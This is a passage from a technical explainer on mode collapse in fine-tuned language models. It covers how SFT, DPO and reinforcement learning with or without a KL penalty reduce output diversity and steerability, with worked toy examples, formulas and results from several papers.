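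The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity from 0.105 to 0.141. Reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078, a drop equal to 37 per cent of the base model's diversity on that task. This stage rewarded the correct final answer, and the model seems to have settled on one way of reaching it. In the Think lineage, reinforcement learning mostly raised semantic diversity slightly, particularly in summaries and code. Losses were largest on questions that people disagree about. On PRISM, whose prompts include contested questions of value, Think lost 78 per cent of the base model's diversity.

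#### How much the RL-Zero result proves

The 93 per cent for RL-Zero is the most striking result in the study, because these models were trained only with reinforcement learning and without a KL penalty. It is not evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because the training mostly changed these models very little, so they would naturally keep the base model's diversity. They answered between 50 and 61 per cent of GSM8K questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time, as expected if nothing had changed.

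Where reinforcement learning had a clear effect, diversity fell in some cases and rose in others. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost about half of the base model's diversity, and the judge preferred one of the three to the base model in 77 per cent of comparisons. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions about format, the model rewarded for following instructions rose from 45 to 60 per cent correct, and its diversity rose from 0.349 to 0.397. Reinforcement learning on a base model can therefore improve answers without making them less diverse, but the Alpaca results show that this isn't guaranteed.

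#### Stories that differ only in their words

For fiction, Karouzos and colleagues used WritingPrompts, a collection of prompts for short stories. Lexical diversity, measured by EAD, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, so a study that counted only distinct words would have reported a large gain. Semantic diversity, however, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score also fell, from 6.9 to 2.6, which means that sixteen stories from Think had about as much variety as two or three entirely different ones.

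Part of that gain may come from a reduction in the fault described earlier, repetition within a text. At the low temperature used in the study, a base model that loops would produce very few distinct phrases. Fine-tuning that stopped the loops would raise EAD even if the model produced fewer different stories. The paper does not test this explanation.

The AI judge also preferred both Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's in about 97 per cent of comparisons. By that measure, a fine-tuned model is the better choice for a person who wants one story, but the choice is harder for someone who wants sixteen different ones. The natural language inference scores complicate it further. Think scored 1.12, close to the base model's 1.16, so its stories still contradicted one another about as often. They may have had different events but much the same theme or tone, though the scores can't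 establish that.

#### Whether the reasoning format is to blame

The Think models might give similar answers because their reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty block of reasoning, which made the models answer immediately. They report that diversity did not recover on any task and conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights, not in the format.

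Their results support this for most tasks. On GSM8K, the final Think model's diversity was 0.051 with reasoning and 0.052 without it, while accuracy fell from 93 to 75 per cent. Summaries are an exception, which the paper's text does not mention. Without reasoning, diversity on the Reddit posts of the TL;DR dataset doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353, and it also rose considerably on two sets of news articles. However, the quality of the summaries fell sharply. On TL;DR, the judge preferred them to a human reference in 13 per cent of cases, compared with 38 per cent with reasoning. Some of the recovered diversity may therefore come from bad summaries.

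### Removed errors and narrower correct answers

All the diversity figures so far include wrong answers. If a base model gets half its answers wrong, much of its diversity can come from mistakes, and losing that diversity is desirable. On tasks where a program can check the answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the diversity of correct answers separately, which shows how much of the lost diversity came from removing mistakes.

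The table compares the base model and the final Instruct model on six tasks. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of programming problems. The last column is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers, calculated from the paper's rounded figures.

| Task | Base, all | Base, correct | Instruct, all | Instruct, correct | Drop remaining among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
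| IFEval | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.135 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 | 0.196 | 0.069 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.145 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.091 | 10% |

Nearly all the diversity lost on HumanEval consisted of errors, compared with hardly any on IFEval. The paper reports similar results for most tasks, with genuine narrowing accounting for 83 per cent of the loss on IFEval, 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics and less than 10 per cent on HumanEval. For MBPP it reports 38 per cent, but its figures for individual models imply 62 per cent for Instruct and 65 per cent for Think. Since 38 and 62 add up to 100, the shares for narrowing and error may be swapped in the text.

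The split is only approximate. The base model solves fewer problems, so its correct answers come from a smaller and probably easier set. This matters most for HumanEval, where it solved only 14 per cent of the problems in sixteen attempts. The embedding model, designed for ordinary prose, may also miss differences in how programs work, so Karouzos and colleagues compared the programs' syntax trees as well. The mean distance between trees was 0.53 for Think's correct HumanEval programs and 0.89 for the base model's correct MBPP programs, so the gap could come partly from the problems being different.

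RL-Zero looks less diverse when only correct answers are counted. One of the six models, which had extra training on code, solved two thirds of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt. Its diversity over all answers was 0.439, slightly above the base model's, but its diversity among correct programs was 0.071, below Instruct's 0.091. In this case, reinforcement learning alone produced correct solutions as similar to each other as those from the full sequence of training. Overall diversity stayed high because the incorrect programs varied widely.

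Narrowing among correct answers can reduce how much a model gains from sampling several answers and taking the most common. On MATH-Algebra, the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and the Think model without its reasoning both answered about 49 per cent of questions correctly, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points, compared with 7 for the Think model. This is only one pair of models, but the paper reports the same pattern in its other mathematics tasks.

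Voting helps a model little if it is already nearly always right. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, to 80 per cent, and Think's by 0.4 points, but Think scored 93 per cent with a single answer. For school mathematics, the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. The same comparison cannot be made for fiction or political questions, because no program can check which of the missing answers were acceptable.

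### Models that are too diverse

Fine-tuning doesn't always leave a model too uniform. On programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues found the two Gemma models too uniform but the two Qwen models too varied, which they call over-dispersion. Instruction tuning had therefore not made the Qwen models less varied than the human programmers.

Some of that excess may come from errors. The human programs had all passed the tests for their problems, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python. A model that makes many different mistakes would look too diverse in this comparison, much as the base model did on HumanEval.

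The paper also explains how supervised fine-tuning on a limited amount of data can err in either direction. Let p be the target distribution for the next token, and suppose that someone repeats the training many times with fresh data. The average of the resulting models differs from p by a bias b, and the individual models vary around that average. The expected collision ratio, which is 1 when the model repeats itself as often as the target, is then

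E[R] = 1 + (variance + Σ b(x)² + 2 Σ p(x) b(x)) / C(p)

where the sums run over all tokens and C(p) is the target's collision probability. The variance and the squared bias can't be negative, so they push towards collapse. The last term can have either sign.

Suppose the target is an even choice between two tokens, and half of the training runs give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 while the other half give the reverse. Two samples from any of these models match with probability 0.58, compared with 0.50 for the target, so R is 1.16. The models are unbiased on average, but random error has made each one insufficiently diverse. Now suppose the target probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and every training run gives 0.6 and 0.4, perhaps because the model started from an even distribution and has not yet learned enough. The last term is now strongly negative and R is 0.63, so the model is too diverse.

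Skobelev and colleagues saw both errors when they trained thousands of small models on artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random values were too diverse with the least data and too uniform at most larger sample sizes. In the tests on human surveys, fine-tuning on a little data could move a model further from human diversity. The smaller Qwen model began close to the diversity of human answers, but early fine-tuning on the American General Social Survey raised its median ratio to 2.22. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys.

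These results apply to supervised fine-tuning on answers sampled from the population that the model should imitate. Most fine-tuning data is not sampled that way. If the answers come from two teacher models, for example, more of them would bring the student closer to the teachers but no closer to human writers.

### Defaults that prompts can no longer override

Almost all the measurements above come from prompts that leave the choice of answer to the model. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, examined what happens when the prompt asks for an alternative. They call it "default collapse" when a model concentrates on one perspective and the prompt specifies none. A model loses steerability if it also becomes worse at adopting another perspective on request. The river metaphor describes default collapse alone, where the alternatives are still available on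 request.

Their experiments use questions about everyday decisions from the CDEval dataset. Each question offers two reasonable actions that represent opposite ends of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model to prefer one end and another copy to prefer the other. To test whether the preference spread to new situations, they held out all questions about work and family, along with a third of the remaining questions. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 with supervised fine-tuning. They also trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO in separate runs, and Llama-3.1 with RLHF.

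Default collapse appeared under all three methods. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the new questions, including those about work and family, within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. The change also appeared in free-form answers, although training used only multiple-choice questions.

Steerability also declined. At the start of training, the models could nearly always follow an instruction to take either side. As training continued, they increasingly chose the trained side regardless of the instruction. The decline came later in free-form answers, and some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it in prose. Under both RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty led to a greater loss of steerability for the same number of training steps.

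Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models refused to take the other side or failed to recognise it. They gave the models a description of one perspective and asked which of the two actions matched it. On most questions where steering failed, recognition failed too, so refusal explains only a small share of the failures. Further fine-tuning on recognition questions alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the default mostly unchanged. The models had evidently not lost the other perspective permanently, even when they no longer produced it on direct request.

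The training was deliberately one-sided, and the paper does not claim that it resembles the training of commercial assistants. In the supervised runs, the optimum gives the trained answer a probability of one, so default collapse is the expected result. It counts as mode collapse only if the developers wanted the model to keep both perspectives. The loss of steerability is more serious, because a developer who wants a firm default might still expect the model to depart from it when explicitly instructed to.

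### Whether reinforcement learning is the cause

Both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's output, although people often attribute mode collapse to reinforcement learning, especially RLHF. Reinforcement learning narrowed Instruct's output on GSM8K, and in Kirk and colleagues' summaries RLHF narrowed output more than supervised fine-tuning did. But supervised fine-tuning caused the largest single loss of diversity in Olmo 3, and in the experiments on cultural values it was enough to produce both default collapse and lost steerability. Olmo 3 doesn't settle how the usual form of RLHF compares, because its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty and relied on rewards that a program could verify.

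Conditional training has the same basic objective as supervised fine-tuning, which is to make the training text more probable. In Olmo 3, training with this objective removed most of the base model's diversity when the text came from two teachers, and restored part of it when the text came from a wider range of sources. Avoiding reward maximisation is therefore not enough to keep a model diverse. Korbak, Bowman and Perez proposed training on webtext, which has a vast number of authors, and any advantage of their method may come as much from that choice of text as from not maximising a reward.

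## What maximising a reward asks for, with and without a KL penalty

Fine-tuning can narrow a model's output either because the objective specifies a narrow distribution or because training fails to reach the broad one it specifies. Korbak, Perez and Buckley separate these causes by treating fine-tuning as two tasks, defining the desired distribution and then approximating it. The first task can be studied mathematically, by working out what a model would write if training succeeded completely.

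### Reward without a penalty

Let q be the distribution of the fine-tuned model and r(x) the reward for text x. Plain reinforcement learning maximises the average reward of the model's samples,

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x).

The average reward is highest when the model writes only the top-scoring text. In the toy example, the base model's average reward is 0.85. Removing the offensive E and keeping the rest in the same proportions raises it to 0.93, and writing only C raises it to 0.99.

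The collapse is complete because the gain from each step never shrinks. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to C adds 0.0004 to the average whether B has a probability of 90 per cent or 2 per cent, so the average keeps rising until B reaches zero.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argue that the optimum would be the same if the training samples came uniformly from all possible texts instead of from the model. A model that learns only from its own samples may settle on a good text without finding others, but better exploration would only make it more certain that training finds C. The argument also doesn't assume a flawed reward, so the collapse doesn't depend on one. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximisation made the output less fluent and less varied, which shows that the problem also occurs in practice.

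### Adding the penalty

With the usual KL penalty, and with p for the base distribution, the objective becomes

J(q) = Σ q(x) r(x) − β · KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) ln(q(x)/p(x)).

The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence from the base model. A model that writes only C has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.15) = 1.90 from the base model. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.19, which leaves a score of 0.80, less than the unchanged base model's 0.85.

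The penalty works text by text. It replaces the reward of x with a net reward,

r(x) − β ln(q(x)/p(x)),

which falls as the model writes x more often relative to the base model. Extra probability on C now brings diminishing returns. At the optimum, all texts must have the same net reward, because otherwise moving probability from a text with a lower one to a text with a higher one would still improve the total. Setting the net reward equal to a constant and solving for q gives

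q\*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts and makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted distribution. Substituting it into the objective confirms that it is the only optimum:

J(q) = β ln Z − β · KL(q‖q\*).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only if q equals q\*. Maximising reward with a KL penalty is therefore the same as bringing the model as close as possible to the tilted distribution. In the toy example with β = 0.1, each of the five continuations has a net reward of 0.93 at the optimum. C's net reward is below its reward of 0.99 because the model writes C nearly twice as often as the base model did, and E's is above its reward of 0.10 because the model almost never writes E.

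These results describe the objective as written, but training code may not optimise that objective. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) points out that some common ways of adding the KL penalty produce a biased gradient.

### Why this counts as Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result. The tilted distribution has the same form, with the base model as the prior and exp(r(x)/β) in place of the likelihood.

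A likelihood can't exceed one, so Korbak, Perez and Buckley assume that rewards are zero or negative. This loses no generality if the rewards have a maximum, because subtracting a constant from all of them changes Z but not the distribution. The "evidence" is then the hypothetical event that the text is satisfactory, which has probability exp(r(x)/β) for text x.

Filtering samples from the base model can produce the tilted distribution exactly, without any reinforcement learning. The filter keeps a sample with reward r with probability exp((r − 0.99)/β), where 0.99 is the highest of the toy rewards, and otherwise discards it and draws again. At β = 0.1, it always keeps C, and it keeps B 67 per cent of the time, D 50 per cent, A 41 per cent, and E about once in every 7,300 times E is drawn.

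If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that x is non-offensive, and β = 1, the tilted distribution is the base distribution conditioned on the text being non-offensive, which is the same formula as the target of conditional training. With β = 0.1, the same reward weights each text by the tenth power of that probability, as if ten independent readers all had to approve it. A text that 95 per cent of readers would approve then gains a factor of 1.7 over one that 90 per cent would approve. With β = 0.01, it is as if a hundred readers had to approve, and the factor is about 220.

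This partly supports the 2023 post's complaint that RLHF leaves the condition unclear. A learned reward is usually a score on an arbitrary scale, so it is hard to say which event the model is conditioned on, and that event changes with β.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley draw the stronger conclusion that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation without a KL penalty degenerates, while other methods that minimise a KL divergence work well without being reinforcement learning. Their example is generative distributional control, which also fits the model to an explicit target and gets comparable results. On this view, RLHF succeeds because of the penalty rather than the maximisation. They acknowledge that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. This is a large gap for diversity, which can depend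 almost entirely on β.

### How much the strength of the penalty matters

The table gives the optimum for the toy example at several strengths.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D | E | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.10 |
| β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.02 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.00003 | 1.88 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.0006 | about 0 | 0.20 |
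| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 1 the model is still varied, but it writes the offensive continuation nearly half as often as before. At β = 0.1 it almost never writes that continuation, and its entropy is 1.88 bits, slightly above the 1.82 bits of the conditional distribution. RLHF with this penalty would therefore produce slightly more diverse output than perfect conditional training. This is partly because B and C happen to have higher rewards than the more common A, so the tilt brings the three probabilities closer together. If A had had the highest reward, the tilt would have increased its lead.

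At β = 0.01, C takes 97 per cent and the entropy falls to 0.20 bits. The offensive continuation, E, already had negligible probability at β = 0.1, so all of the further loss of entropy comes from the small reward differences among the four acceptable continuations. B's reward is 0.04 below C's, so the tilt multiplies C's probability relative to B's by exp(0.04/0.01), or about 55. At β = 0.1, the same gap gives a factor of 1.5.

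A learned reward is unlikely to be that precise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley cite two RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with each other about 68 and 72 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to such judgements may well rank C above B by accident, and if the KL penalty is weak, that error determines what the model writes.

The formula depends on the rewards and β only through the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If a developer reports β without the scale of the rewards, readers can't tell how strong the penalty is.

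### When the reward is pass or fail

Suppose the reward is not graded but is 1 for each of the acceptable continuations A to D and 0 for E. Before rescaling, the tilt multiplies the probabilities of A to D by exp(1/β) and leaves E's unchanged, so A stays four times as likely as D at every value of β. The penalty affects only how probability is split between E and the other four. E's share is 3.9 per cent at β = 1 and about five in a million at β = 0.1.

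As β approaches zero, so does E's share, and the limit is the conditional distribution, whose entropy is 1.82 bits. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) states the general result for any verifier that marks answers as correct or incorrect. It adds that the conditional distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model of all distributions that always pass. In the toy example, that divergence is ln(1/0.9), or 0.11. Writing only A would also always pass, but its divergence is 0.92.

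Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. At zero, any mixture of A, B, C and D has an average reward of 1, and so does A alone. The objective therefore doesn't favour the varied mixture, and the outcome depends on where training starts and how it proceeds. The final stage of Olmo 3's training uses no KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the conditional distribution, though Kruszewski and colleagues argue that, in practice, training with a weak penalty still tends to lose variety on the way there.

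Conditional training can also collapse the toy distribution. With a threshold of 0.95, only B and C get the "good" label, and the target has 0.95 bits of entropy. Raising the threshold to 0.96 leaves only C, which reduces the entropy to zero.

| Method | Preference | Target in the toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with a weak KL penalty | Graded | Almost only C |
| Reward with a weak KL penalty | Pass or fail | A to D in base proportions |
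| Conditioning | Threshold of 0.90 | A to D in base proportions |
| Conditioning | Threshold of 0.96 | Only C |

The contrast in the 2023 argument therefore depends as much on whether preferences are graded or thresholded as on whether the method is reinforcement learning or conditioning. A graded reward scores some acceptable texts higher than others, and a weak KL penalty magnifies the effect of those differences. A threshold removes the differences among the texts that pass, as long as it is lenient enough to let several through. Conditional training applies a threshold by design and RLHF usually uses a graded reward, so the two methods tend to have different targets. But a developer could remove much of this difference by changing the reward, without giving up reinforcement learning.

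### Whether the penalty only delays collapse

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same tilted distribution and reach a much less favourable conclusion. They argue that under commonly used settings the optimum is "often by construction unimodal", meaning that it has one peak. This claim is narrower than the title, which suggests that the penalty never preserves diversity. In the 2026 conference abstract, they drop the word "unimodal" and say instead that targets tend to concentrate on a single high-reward region. In both versions, they accept that other settings give several peaks.

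The argument uses the ratio between two texts at the optimum, from which Z cancels:

q\*(x)/q\*(y) = (p(x)/p(y)) · exp((r(x) − r(y))/β)

It has two main consequences, and they differ in how much they tell against RLHF.

If rewards vary and β is small, the exponential term outweighs the base model's probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues take β = 0.001, which they describe as common, and a reward gap of 0.1 between two texts to which the base model gives equal probability. The text with the higher reward ends up about 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. This is mode collapse, and it is more extreme than in the toy example at β = 0.01.

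The second case is a set of correct answers with equal rewards, as in RLVR. The exponential is then 1, so the answers keep the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. If one correct answer is much more probable than the others in the base model, it is also much more probable in the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they use the standard of evenness, informally calling a target "multimodal" if all high-reward samples have a high probability. The same result fully meets the standard of fidelity.

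The 2023 argument relies on fidelity, so this part of the critique does not affect it. If the standard is evenness instead, the objection applies equally to conditional training, because conditioning also preserves the base model's ratios. Any unevenness in those ratios comes from the base model, and neither method was meant to correct it.

A third paper, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), uses an even weaker standard. It proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives a non-zero probability to every output that had one in the base model, and presents this as avoiding mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee has little practical value. In the toy example with β = 0.01, D has a probability of 0.0006, so a user would need about 1,700 samples on average to see it once. Because their standards differ, papers that agree on the formula can disagree about whether the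 penalty prevents mode collapse or is designed to cause it.

#### Choosing between familiar and highly rated texts

When two texts differ in both reward and base probability, a single value of β makes them equally likely:

β = (r(y) − r(x)) / (ln p(x) − ln p(y))

For A and C this is 0.09/0.98, or about 0.092. With a stronger penalty the optimum gives more probability to the familiar A, and with a weaker one it gives more to the highly rated C. The crossing point is 0.106 for A and B, and 0.078 for B and C. All three are close to 0.1, which is why the toy distribution is so even at that strength. With millions of possible texts, no single β can balance every pair.

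Researchers have also tried to preserve diversity by reversing the order of the divergence. The usual penalty averages over the fine-tuned model's samples and has the name reverse KL. A forward KL penalty averages over the base model's samples, so it is very costly to abandon a text that the base model writes often. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the optimum to

q(x) = β p(x) / (Λ − r(x)),

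where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Applied to the toy example with β = 0.01, the formula gives C a probability of 0.88 and an entropy of 0.70 bits. This is more varied than the 0.20 bits under the usual penalty, but still far from the conditional distribution, and it leaves the offensive E with a probability of about 0.1 per cent. The shape of the rewards matters more than the direction of the penalty, as GX-Chen and colleagues conclude.

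#### Rewarding good answers for being rare

Their own remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward. It first picks a threshold for good answers and takes the good answer z that the base model finds most likely. Every good answer x then gets the reward

r(z) + β (ln p(z) − ln p(x)).

The second term exactly cancels the base model's preference. In the toy example with a threshold of 0.90 and β = 0.1, z is A, and the rarer D gets a reward of 1.04 instead of 0.92. The optimum gives A, B, C and D a probability of one quarter each, so the entropy is 2 bits.

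The threshold makes MARA, like conditional training, less sensitive to small differences in reward. But MARA also overrides the base model's proportions, so mistakes in the reward do more harm. If a strange text passes the threshold by error, conditional training keeps it rare, whereas MARA aims to make it as likely as the best answer. MARA also spreads probability evenly over texts rather than ideas, so an idea with many possible wordings gets a larger share.

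GX-Chen and colleagues tested the theory by training a model with 3 billion parameters to produce 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. With the ordinary objective, all but one of the runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often.

The ordinary runs collapsed further than the theory predicts. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a well-trained model should still write 2 sometimes, unless the base model almost never did. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, but evidently not all did. The optimum has even more trouble explaining this, because it never favours the less likely of two equally rewarded answers. At least part of the collapse must come from the training process rather than the target.

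In a second experiment, they trained a chat model with 1.7 billion parameters against a learned reward and tested it on creative questions.

| Model | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (RLOO) | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 0.193 | 4.62 |

The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so ordinary training caused no clear loss on that measure. It did reduce semantic diversity by 13 per cent, and MARA did not restore it. MARA improved the scores from a separate reward model, and its forward KL version gave more distinct answers than ordinary training, but the experiment only modestly supports the claim that collapse follows from the objective. The target distributions may be as narrow as the theory says, but short training runs may stop well before reaching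 them.

### A preference for typical text

So far the argument has taken the reward as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, locate a cause of mode collapse in the preference data. They cite findings in psychology that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and suppose that annotators therefore favour typical text even when it is no better. If the base model's log-probability measures how typical a text is, the reward becomes

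r(x) = u(x) + α ln p(x),

where u(x) is the true quality of the text and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the tilted distribution gives

q\*(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(u(x)/β) · exp((α/β) ln p(x)).

The last factor is simply p(x) raised to the power α/β, so

q\*(x) ∝ p(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(x)/β).

Any positive α raises the base probabilities to a power above 1, which favours texts that were already likely. A weaker KL penalty makes the power larger. The effect is like lowering the temperature, but it applies to whole texts instead of single tokens.

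Suppose that the four acceptable continuations in the toy example are equally good and that α is twice β, so that the power is 3. Leaving E aside, A has a weight of 0.40³ = 0.064, B 0.0156, C 0.0034 and D 0.001. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.76, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.01, and the entropy is 1.0 bit, compared with 1.82 for the conditional distribution. This is mode collapse by the standard of fidelity, and it happens even though the texts are equally good. A better reward model or better optimisation would not prevent it, because either would only reproduce the annotators' taste more faithfully.

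A pass-or-fail label limits the loss of diversity. If the same taste makes raters fail some unusual texts, the model loses those texts, but the texts that pass keep their proportions relative to each other. The power law arises because a graded reward also reflects the raters' mild preferences among acceptable texts.

#### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that were rated equally correct, the more typical answer tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A lead of one standard deviation in log-probability multiplied an answer's odds of being rated more helpful by 1.4 to 1.5.

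The result shows that typicality predicts helpfulness ratings even after accounting for correctness. It is less certain that this is a bias, because correctness is only one part of quality. A clear, well-organised answer may be both more probable and truly more helpful, and the estimate of bias would include that effect.

Zhang and colleagues also tested five base models on four preference datasets and found that the models assigned the preferred answer the higher probability 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This test does not control for quality, and in one dataset the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than people.

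The estimate also has to be adjusted for length, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole text. For answers that are all n tokens long, the average is ln p(x)/n, so the power becomes 1 + α/(nβ). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.01, the power is 2.9 for a 30-token joke but only 1.2 for a 300-token story. If the estimate carries over to other kinds of answer, typicality bias could explain why a model keeps telling the same few jokes, but it would explain much less of the similarity between long stories.

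The timing of the loss in diversity also limits what typicality bias can explain. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems from the Tulu 3 model family after each training stage. It fell from 45.4 per cent in the base model to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and then to 10.8 per cent after DPO. The first drop was larger in absolute terms, and it came before training on preference pairs. Typicality bias might account for the second drop, which roughly halved the remaining diversity.

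#### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized Sampling, the remedy the paper is named after, changes the prompt and leaves the model as it is. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. When the prompt requests one joke, that response is one particular joke, but when it requests a distribution, the most typical response is a varied list.

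In the final training stages of Tulu 3, this prompt kept the diversity of poems at around 30 per cent, about two thirds of the base model's level. Across creative writing tasks, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the semantic diversity of a direct request. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states with probabilities and averaged ten answers, the result was close to the states' frequencies in a collection of pretraining text. Larger models gained more.

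These results show that prompting could still recover much of the lost variety, as some of janus's prompts had already suggested. But they don't establish that typicality bias caused the loss, because the same prompt could restore variety in a model that had collapsed for any other reason.

It is also unclear how much the probabilities contribute. Zhang and colleagues had people rate from 1 to 4 how much the two outputs in each pair differed, and included a plain request for a list as a comparison.

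| Task | Direct request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list gave nearly all of the improvement. For poems and stories, the probabilities seem to have mattered more.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested Verbalized Sampling independently, with less favourable results. It compared the original Verbalized Sampling prompt with a simple instruction to give all the answers to a question, and measured the share of valid answers that appeared in the first 100. The simple instruction covered 92 per cent with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters and 93 per cent with GPT-4o, while Verbalized Sampling covered 89 and 78 per cent. The placement of the instruction contributed to this gap. When the simple instruction was in the system prompt, as the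 Verbalized Sampling prompt was, it covered 83 and 76 per cent, slightly less than Verbalized Sampling. For questions with a list of known answers, requesting many answers at once accounts for most of the gain in diversity, and having the model state their probabilities adds little.

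## How training can narrow the output further than its objective requires

Training changes a model in small steps, estimates each step from a limited number of samples and stops at some point. Stopping early may leave the model more varied than the optimum of its objective, but training can also make it less varied than that optimum. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with the numbers 1 and 2, nearly every ordinary run lost one of two equally rewarded answers.

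### Why the commoner of two good outputs gains faster

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this kind of collapse to the update rule. They analyse a simplified model that chooses among whole outputs. Each output i has an adjustable number, its logit, and its probability pᵢ is proportional to the exponential of that logit. The output's advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the average reward of the model's current outputs. Policy gradient, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, moves the logits in the direction that raises the average reward fastest. In the limit of very small steps (gradient flow), each logit changes at the rate pᵢaᵢ, so for any two outputs

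d/dt ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where t is training time. The probabilities appear because the model learns from its own samples, and a common output turns up in more of them. If two outputs have the same positive advantage, the commoner one gains faster.

A new example has three possible outputs and no KL penalty. Outputs A and B are good and earn a reward of 1, while C is bad and earns 0. The base model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.10 and C 0.60. The average reward is therefore 0.40, and A and B both have an advantage of 0.60, but A's logit rises at a rate of 0.18 and B's at 0.06.

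The eventual ratio depends on how far training has removed C. Let s be the share of good outputs, r the share of A among them, and w = 2r − 1. The log-ratio of A to B then grows at the rate s(1 − s)w, and the log-odds of a good output at s(1 − s)(3 + w²)/2. Dividing one rate by the other eliminates time, and integrating shows that the quantity

3 ln w − 2 ln(1 − w²)

rises by exactly as much as the log-odds of a good output. In the base model w is 0.5 and the quantity is −1.50. When 90 per cent of outputs are good, the log-odds have risen by 2.60, so the quantity is 1.10. This gives w = 0.78, or a ratio of about 8 to 1.

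| Good outputs | A | B | C | Ratio of A to B | Entropy among good outputs (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (base model) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 24 | 0.24 |
| 99.9% | 0.986 | 0.013 | 0.001 | 74 | 0.10 |
| Conditional distribution | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 0.81 |

The probability of B rises at first, to about 0.125 when roughly 70 per cent of outputs are good, and then falls. At 90 per cent, B is as likely to be sampled as it was from the base model. B becomes rare only when the model has almost stopped making mistakes, and by then further training brings very little reward.

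### Whether the collapse is inevitable

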